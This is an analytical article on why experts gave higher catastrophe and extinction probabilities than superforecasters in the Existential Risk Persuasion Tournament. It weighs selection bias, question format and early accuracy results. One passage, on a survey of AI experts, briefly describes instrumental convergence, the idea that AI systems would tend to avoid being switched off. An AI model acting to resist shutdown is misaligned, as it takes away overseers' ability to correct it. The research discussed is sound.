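# Why experts gave higher catastrophe probabilities than superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

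## How far apart were the experts and the superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It asked participants how likely artificial intelligence (AI), pathogens, nuclear weapons and other causes were to bring about a global catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. Experts on these risks gave much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

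The experts gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than the superforecasters, but nobody can yet tell which group was more accurate, because most of the period up to 2100 still lies ahead. Some of the tournament's shorter-run questions have resolved, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk. The two groups could also both be wrong in the same direction, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, pointed out in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

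### How the tournament worked

Some of the superforecasters had earned that label in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues. Others had done best in later tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. Their track record is mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about two years, such as the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold. The XPT had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, swaps these two numbers but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been 89 superforecasters, not 80.

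The experts worked on AI, biological risk, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. FRI recruited some of them through organisations concerned with such risks. An expert answering questions in their own field counts as a "domain expert".

Forecasting had four stages. Participants first made their estimates alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other directly. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. Everyone had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, and each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words by Karger's estimate.

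FRI paid forecasters for accuracy and for persuasion. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) explains that FRI could promise prizes for accurate forecasts on questions that resolve in 2024 or 2030. For later dates, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and closer predictions earned higher scores. This method rewards skill at predicting other forecasters, which FRI calls intersubjective accuracy, because it cannot reward a forecast for 2100 for being true. For persuasion, FRI gave cash to the forecasters whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

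### The size of the gap

In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Extinction meant that the human population fell below 5,000.

The table gives the median end-of-tournament forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the engineered pathogen figures from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The experts are domain experts in the AI, pathogen and nuclear rows, and experts from all fields combined in the last two.

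| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | 3% | 0.8% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Engineered-pathogen extinction | 1% | 0.01% | 1.0 | 100 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
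| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6.0 |

The gap in percentage points was largest for AI, where the experts' probability of catastrophe was nearly ten points higher than the superforecasters'. AI does not stand out from the other two causes when the gap is measured as a ratio. The experts' probability of extinction was about seven times the superforecasters' for nuclear war, almost the same multiple as for AI, and a hundred times for engineered pathogens.

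That last figure is the least reliable in the table. FRI feared that open discussion of how a pathogen might kill most of humanity could spread dangerous ideas, so it moved these questions from the main tournament to surveys before and after it. Participants gave no written reasons for their answers, and only seven biological experts answered the second survey. The main tournament did ask whether an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The experts' median was 10.25%, and the superforecasters' was 4%.

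Which measure matters depends on what the forecasts are used for. Karger's example is a cost-benefit calculation, which multiplies a probability by the size of a loss, so a probability ten times as high makes the expected loss ten times as high, however small both numbers are. But a government that wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% needs to know the absolute probability. It would have an urgent problem if it accepted the experts' 12%, but would already have met its target if it accepted the superforecasters' 2.13%.

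The size of the ratio makes a large difference in Clancy's study of whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm, given that the same progress could help someone engineer a pandemic. The yearly extinction risk Clancy derives from the domain experts' forecasts is about 140 times the one derived from the superforecasters'. Using the experts' figures, speeding up science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. That threshold rises to between 19,000 and 91,000 years using the superforecasters' figures.

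The gap also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For AI extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. The ratio falls to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100. The difference in percentage points grows, though, because both groups' probabilities rise.

Comparing each group's extinction figure with its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of where the disagreement sits. For AI, the experts' extinction median is a quarter of their catastrophe median and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth, so the two groups differed mainly over whether a catastrophe would happen at all. For nuclear weapons the shares are about 7% and 2%. Here the groups were only a factor of two apart on catastrophe, and much of the gap on extinction comes from how many people they expected to survive one. (Dividing one median by another is crude,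 since the middle forecaster on one question need not be the middle forecaster on the other.)

Experts did not give higher probabilities for every risk. For extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, the two groups' medians were almost identical, at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts were not simply worse at handling small probabilities, and notes that the historical record can be used to estimate how often such events occur. The forecasts for natural pathogens support that interpretation less well. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe was slightly higher than the experts', at 1% against 0.85%, but the experts' median for extinction was more than five times the superforecasters', at 0.01% against 0.0018%.

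### The reasons forecasters wrote down

Each team summarised its arguments in a shared document, and FRI staff searched these for the points that separated high forecasts from low ones. By then most teams contained both experts and superforecasters, and some members wrote far more than others. The arguments can therefore be attributed to people with higher or lower forecasts, but not neatly to experts or superforecasters, even though experts gave higher forecasts on average.

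Forecasters disagreed about the base rate of nuclear catastrophe, the past frequency that forecasts commonly start from and then adjust. Most said it was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years. Some forecasters applied the "rule of three", which says that an event that has not occurred in *n* trials could still have a true frequency of up to about 3/*n*. For 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that allows a rate of up to about 4% a year.

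People with higher forecasts gave more weight to the near misses of the Cold War, such as the Cuban missile crisis. Some tried to list these incidents and estimate how likely each had been to end in war, but others objected that both the list and the probabilities were subjective. Forecasters also disagreed about whether the war in Ukraine and the tension between China and the United States had made the period unusually dangerous, or whether it only seemed so because of recent news.

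The other large dispute concerned nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some thought that even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could cause it, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Those with lower forecasts also argued that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on remote islands or in the Arctic would probably survive. A few suspected that arms control campaigners had written much of the research on nuclear winter. FRI suggests that this dispute may explain why the groups were further apart on nuclear extinction than on nuclear catastrophe, which is consistent with the shares calculated above.

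Forecasters had more history to go on for natural pathogens. Teams most often put the yearly chance of an outbreak killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35%, or 20% to 24% by 2100. Most forecasters went well below this, citing vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. The experts ended at 8.14% and the superforecasters at 3.63%. As reasons not to go so low, some teams mentioned ageing populations, faster travel, and changes in climate and land use that could expose people to new diseases.

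On engineered pathogens, most teams expected technology to make dangerous work possible for more people, and several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defence. Forecasters disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus that is both lethal and highly contagious, and about why anyone would want one. Those who saw little strategic value in biological weapons argued that an attacker cannot aim them and has easier ways to kill. Others replied that a state without nuclear arms might want biological weapons as a deterrent, that a group bent on killing everyone would not care about aim, and that future weapons might be targetable.

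The forecasts for specific biological events make the gap in overall biological risk harder to understand. Experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, slightly fewer than the 0.68 superforecasters expected. Experts expected more biological attacks on that scale, 3.4 compared with 2, but their median for attacks killing more than 100,000 people was zero, below the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each type of event, or that the experts may have had in mind something the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Without written reasons for the extinction forecasts, there is no way to choose between these explanations.

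### How little the debate changed

After months of paid argument, the two groups still disagreed about as much as they had at the start. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, remembers some good exchanges in which a forecaster conceded an overlooked fact and revised a forecast. In others, an expert would cite the risk estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would answer that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

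The forecasts moved most clearly on AI. Between the first stage and the last, the domain experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The difference in percentage points halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger is wary of attributing even this change to persuasion, because news about AI safety during those months could have had the same effect, and because the usual test of statistical significance treats the forecasts as independent, although people made them while talking to one another.

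The gap on extinction from engineered pathogens widened between the two surveys. The superforecasters' median fell by a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly. Half of the fourteen biological experts who answered the first survey did not answer the second, so part of the change in the experts' median may be due to the change in who responded.

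## Did the choice of experts, or the form of the questions, produce the gap?

Before the debate began, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was twelve times the superforecasters'. The experts may have known things the superforecasters did not. But FRI may also have recruited experts who were more worried than their colleagues, or asked its questions in a way that led some people to give high numbers. Either could produce a gap even if both groups were equally well informed.

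### Selection into the field and into the study

Selection bias can enter at two points. People who already worry about a risk may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The most worried researchers in the field may also be more likely to volunteer for a study of the risk and to stay until the end.

The second effect can be large. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 80 put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.5% and 20 put it at 10%. If 5% of the first group and 40% of the second volunteer for a study, it gets four people who say 0.5% and eight who say 10%. The median is then 10% among the volunteers, compared with 0.5% in the field. The mean moves less, from 2.4% to 6.8%, but FRI's main results are medians.

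If the organisers knew what share of worried and unworried people volunteered, they could correct the distortion by counting each unworried volunteer twenty times and each worried one two and a half times. They don't know these shares, because people who ignore an invitation don't report their forecasts.

Surveying the whole field would remove this second effect but not the first. If the 20 worried researchers had chosen the field because they already believed in a 10% risk, little of that belief would come from what they learned there. But Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that career choice could bias AI researchers towards low estimates, presumably because people who think advanced AI is dangerous may prefer not to build it. The direction of the bias would then depend on whether a study recruits mainly people who build AI or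 people who study its dangers.

### Whom FRI recruited

FRI contacted university departments, research laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI chose 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. They ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology.

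Many of the experts had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats reducing existential risk as one of its main goals. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

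The 42% of experts who had been to a meetup were a large enough share to move the median a long way. If all of them had given higher forecasts than every other expert, the overall median would be higher than about six in seven of the non-attendees' forecasts. The two groups' forecasts surely overlapped, but the extreme case gives an idea of how far the reported median could be from the view of an expert outside the movement.

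The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) accepts that its recruitment of biological experts probably favored people who were more concerned about catastrophe. When a reader asked about the experts' backgrounds, FRI replied that several of its recruitment channels were close to effective altruism or dealt directly with existential risk. It expected its biological experts to be more concerned about catastrophe than, for instance, people who attend the Global Health Security Conference. It added that it was unclear what a representative sample of such experts would look like, since the field has no agreed membership. FRI counted fourteen biological experts, two more than in the main report. Eight were graduate students and one was a professor.

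However, the experts' forecasts differed from effective altruism's best-known estimates. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk over the following century at 10% for AI, about 3% for engineered pathogens and 0.1% for nuclear war. The XPT experts' median forecasts of extinction were about a third of Ord's figures for AI and pathogens. For nuclear war, as a reader pointed out beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, their median was more than five times Ord's figure, even though existential risk is a broader category than extinction. If links to effective altruism had been the main influence on the nuclear experts, their median would probably have been lower.

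Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, saw little evidence that either group knew much about AI beyond what McCluskey already knew, and suggested that many of the changes in forecasts might have been "the blind leading the blind". This is one participant's impression, and it applies to the superforecasters as much as to the experts. The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, reviewed FRI's report in 2024. According to *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison that The Unjournal asked an AI model to write, the review raised the questions of whether FRI had chosen its experts reasonably and allowed for bias caused by dropout.

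About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another reader of the announcement argued that joining the tournament was natural for a superforecaster but strange for an expert with a full-time job, so the experts who joined and stayed would be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might end humanity. This reader proposed giving everyone a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields who had as little spare time as the experts. If the academics who agreed to take part also gave high forecasts, willingness to join would look like a better explanation than expertise.

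A simpler reason for leaving is the workload. One participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and waiting more than a week for teammates to respond. Dropout cannot have created the gap on AI, because that gap was widest in the first stage. It also does not explain why the groups moved further apart on engineered pathogens, because FRI found the same changes when it compared only the people who answered both surveys.

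### Why the same people worried about everything

XPT participants who gave higher probabilities for risks from AI also tended to give higher probabilities for biological and nuclear risks. If specialist knowledge were the main reason for the experts' high forecasts, one might instead expect experts to stand out mostly in their own subject. An AI researcher would know of dangers in AI that a nuclear expert had missed, but would have no such advantage on nuclear war.

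Domain experts, non-domain experts and general existential-risk experts all thought biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, and so did the superforecasters. The expert subgroups are too small to compare in much more detail. For the 15 general experts, for example, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the median for total extinction risk was about five times the lower end.

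The correlation suggests that the same factor influenced people's forecasts on all the topics. It could be temperament, a belief that governments handle new dangers badly, or membership of a community that discusses all these risks together. The choice of experts would then matter a great deal, because recruiting people with that trait would raise the experts' medians on every topic.

But such a correlation does not show that the worry is unfounded. Someone who correctly concluded that governments cooperate badly in emergencies would also have reason to raise all three forecasts. The risks are also connected, since an AI system could help someone make a pathogen or could make a war between nuclear powers more likely.

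A general tendency to give high probabilities is a less convincing explanation. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The experts as a whole also matched the superforecasters' very low estimate for extinction from asteroids and other natural causes. Whatever raised the experts' forecasts seems to have affected only those for long-term risks caused by humans.

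### Asking a different set of experts

The best way to check whether the results depend on which experts joined the study is to recruit experts in another way and compare their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now regularly surveys a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 these experts put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The questions were similar to one that defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population.

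The 5% is less than half the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for 2100, but more than twice the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. The panel's experts gave 10% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which is half the XPT experts' figure and almost the same as the superforecasters' 9%.

These results support the suspicion that the XPT attracted unusually worried experts. They do not prove it, because the two surveys were four years apart and their wording was not identical. AI became far more capable in those years, which could have raised experts' estimates, but experts may also have found reasons to worry less. The superforecasters' views may have changed too, so their 2022 median is an imperfect comparison for experts in 2026. Joining an expert panel is also voluntary, so this one may have its own selection bias.

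A larger survey, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, recruited researchers who had published at AI conferences rather than people concerned with existential risk. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 of its 2,778 participants answered a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, higher than the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction by 2100. One would expect a higher number because the survey question covered more outcomes and had no deadline. Still, if the XPT's experts had been far more worried than AI researchers in general, the survey should have produced a much lower number.

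The mean in that survey was 16.2%, more than three times the median, so a minority of the researchers must have given very high probabilities. When a field is this divided, the median can shift considerably if people with some views are more likely to volunteer than others, as in the invented example. Even a survey of thousands has this problem if most of the people invited do not reply.

### Do people worry because they know more?

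It is hard to tell whether people who have studied a risk are more worried about it because of what they learned or because worried people are more likely to study it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety research and their opinions about catastrophic risk. The experts least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned.

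One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% of the experts said they knew it well or fairly well. Another was scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the experts familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

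Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the same numbers would appear if people who were already worried sought out the research and unworried people saw no reason to read it. Recruitment may also have strengthened the association. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came through a safety fellowship in Cambridge, which almost guarantees that they knew the terms and took the risks seriously. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and Field acknowledges that those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. The association is also fairly weak in places. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

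An experiment can do better because it gives people information and then measures whether their opinions change. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the passages had an effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge creates worry, since a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

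People's views did change in a study by Kestin and Soares, who surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. In the talk, Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. People who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most, by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

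There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The talk shows that arguments can persuade newcomers, but not that the arguments are right.

The audience's answers before the talk are more informative about selection. Their median was about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and some from the surveys being more than two years apart. But people who choose to attend a talk on how AI may kill everyone are not a random sample. Unlike in Field's survey, those who already knew the subject well did not start with higher estimates than those who knew little. Knowledge may make little difference to the estimates of people who came because they were already worried.

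### Percentages and odds

The way FRI asked for probabilities may also have influenced the answers. In an FRI survey of the general public, the median probability of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, it was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, as in election forecasts, and see odds used for rare events such as winning a lottery. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore write "1%" when asked for a percentage and "1 in a million" when asked for odds. But the two formats also came with different examples of known probabilities, which could themselves have been anchors. Readers of FRI's announcement proposed switching the examples, so that some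 people would answer in percentages after seeing very rare events and others in odds after seeing common ones.

An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the format probably mattered less in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed opinions about the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than the public is. The critic who had raised the problem agreed, but said that such a large effect could shrink a great deal and still matter.

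The question format can explain the ratio between the two groups' forecasts only if it affected the groups differently. If asking for odds had lowered everyone's forecasts a thousandfold, the experts' median for AI extinction would have fallen from 3% to 0.003% and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.00038%. The experts' median would still have been about eight times as high, although the difference in percentage points would have almost vanished. If, as the critic supposed, the superforecasters' forecasts had fallen a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the experts' median would have been 0.0003%, slightly below the superforecasters'.

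No result from the XPT suggests such a lopsided effect. The experts gave very small percentages when they thought an event very unlikely, as they did for extinction from AI by 2030. The groups also disagreed about catastrophe from any cause, for which the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%, and people are used to percentages of that size.

FRI's background material may also have anchored participants' forecasts. For the AI question, it listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were exactly 5%, and the experts' first-stage median was 6%. But the superforecasters had the same list and started at 0.5%, so the list could have produced the gap only if experts were much more inclined to follow it. It may even have lowered some forecasts. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated the 10% on the list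 as the most pessimistic respectable answer and did not want to exceed it.

Giving experts and superforecasters the same question in both formats would show whether the format affects them differently. In its 2023 report, FRI listed finding better ways to elicit very low probabilities as one of its next steps, and the employee who defended the tournament's format said a project on the problem was under way.

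## Did the experts know more, or did the superforecasters forecast better?

FRI's choice of experts probably explains some of the gap. The experts may also have understood the dangers better, or the superforecasters may have been better at turning limited knowledge into sensible probabilities.

The argument for trusting the experts is strongest for AI. Anyone who follows the news has some idea of how international politics works, and past wars and elections provide base rates. Advanced AI has no such history, and in 2022 newspapers wrote little about the technical side of AI safety, so a researcher might know of dangers that would not occur to a generalist. McCluskey, the superforecaster quoted earlier, recalled that many of the others thought recent progress in AI was another round of hype. One could not see how an AI could ever understand causality until McCluskey mentioned the work of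 Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different expectations of how powerful it would become this century.

The superforecasters' advantage is their forecasting record. Good forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Hadshar notes that superforecasters may also be less prone to groupthink than specialists. And a forecast of human extinction is partly a forecast about politics and war, because an AI system that threatened humanity would have to overcome governments and armies, and AI researchers are not experts on those.

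The superforecasters' track record covers short-range questions, and Hadshar found little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. A few participants also doubted how carefully FRI had chosen its superforecasters. One said they were not a superforecaster, although FRI apparently counted them as one, and remembered a teammate who thought humanity could die out only if God decided to end the world. These accounts come from a handful of teams, and a few careless answers would barely change the median of 88 forecasts.

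### Earlier contests between forecasters and experts

According to a popular claim, superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by about 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found that the study behind this claim had not compared the two groups directly. The analysts lost to an algorithm that combined the forecasts of many people, most of them not superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, that had little trading. A prediction market of ordinary forecasters did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of the forecasters did notably worse. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, has since said that it has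 no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

Even a fair contest with the intelligence analysts would have shown little about how well experts forecast in their own fields. Analysts specialise, but the tournament's questions covered the whole world, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

Few other studies have compared experts with skilled generalists. The best one in the review found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. An unpublished extension of another study, the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. The reviewers thought expertise might matter more in a field as complex as machine learning, but were only 40% confident of this.

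### The first XPT questions to resolve

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The questions covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Overall, the superforecasters and the domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

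The experts made better forecasts about AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four tests. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts. The fourth test, the International Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest for school students. AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

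| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, but there the experts' medians were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with the 0.60 million the experts had expected and the superforecasters' 0.32 million.

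In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Their better results on AI may reflect special knowledge or a tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own technology, but two technologies are too few to tell which.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule.

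### Faster AI and more dangerous AI

The Olympiad result is evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. The experts had given it a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so it favours the experts' view by about 3.7 to 1. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should now give the experts' view a probability of about 79%.

The four results in the table are not independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, that AI models improved faster than people expected. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply their ratios, which would give odds of about 65 to 1.

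More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of progress with what various groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

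Many people working in AI underestimated how fast it would progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who sits on FRI's expert panel, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so the comparison is less systematic than FRI's, but the errors are large and mostly in the same direction. Most forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

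The experts' better forecasts of test scores, which measure how fast AI improves, do not show that their forecasts of catastrophe were better. A person can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep AI under control.

A survey at the end of the XPT gives some idea of how much the disagreement depends on the pace of AI progress. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, and the gap in percentage points grew. If the survey is a fair guide,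 the superforecasters could accept that they had been wrong about the arrival of AGI and still see much less danger in it than the experts did.

The ratio fell further, to three, when the survey described the change as a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy. However, only 23 AI experts answered these questions, which were worded more loosely than those in the main tournament.

### How much a quiet decade would prove

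Evidence about the danger itself will come much more slowly. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%, and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. If none happens, the experts will have given the actual outcome a probability of 99.65% and the superforecasters 99.99%. The ratio of the two is 1.003, so the odds would shift towards the superforecasters by about 0.3%. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters a 50.1% chance of being right.

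Waiting longer helps little. The median forecasts for 2050 were 5% for experts and 0.73% for superforecasters. By the same calculation, if no AI catastrophe happened by then, even odds would shift about 4.5% towards the superforecasters, giving them a 51.1% chance of being right. If none happened by 2100, the odds would shift by only 11%, because the experts thought that outcome was 88% likely. A catastrophe before 2030, by contrast, would favour the experts by 35 to 1.

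This calculation treats each group's median as a single theory about the world, although people within each group disagreed widely. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, that would refute the forecast of anyone who was nearly certain of one, but not the typical expert's forecast.

Other questions could show sooner which group forecasts better, but the two groups often gave similar answers to them. For instance, both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the actual number will not favour either group. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that at least some of its short-run questions had failed as early signs of existential risk. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried also made short-run forecasts that hardly differed. Karger compared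 the problem to standing near the start of a curve, where it is hard to tell whether the line will stay flat or grow exponentially.

It is therefore not surprising that accuracy on the resolved questions had no correlation with estimates of risk for 2100.

The next questions resolve in 2030, and one of them, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, may be more informative. The experts gave this a 9% probability and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to one. But this is another question about what AI can do, not whether it will cause a catastrophe.

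### Predicting other people's predictions

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains the reasoning behind reciprocal scoring, which FRI used for the long-range questions. The paper proposes dividing highly accurate forecasters at random into two teams and asking each to predict the other's median forecast. If a team expects the other to think carefully and answer honestly, its best strategy is to work out the most likely true answer, because the other team will be trying to do the same. The organisers can then score a forecast about the distant future within days.

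The method fails if the teams collude or if both settle on an obvious guess without doing any work, so the rules have to discourage both. It also becomes less informative when people know that the groups disagree. XPT participants had to predict the answers of experts and superforecasters separately, so an expert who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12% could score well by predicting that superforecasters would say 2%, without changing their own estimate.

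The Forecasting Research Institute found that people in the XPT who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. The most successful fifth of the AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. Their median for extinction was 0.24%, compared with 3%. The most successful fifth of the superforecasters also gave lower estimates than their group as a whole, at 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction.

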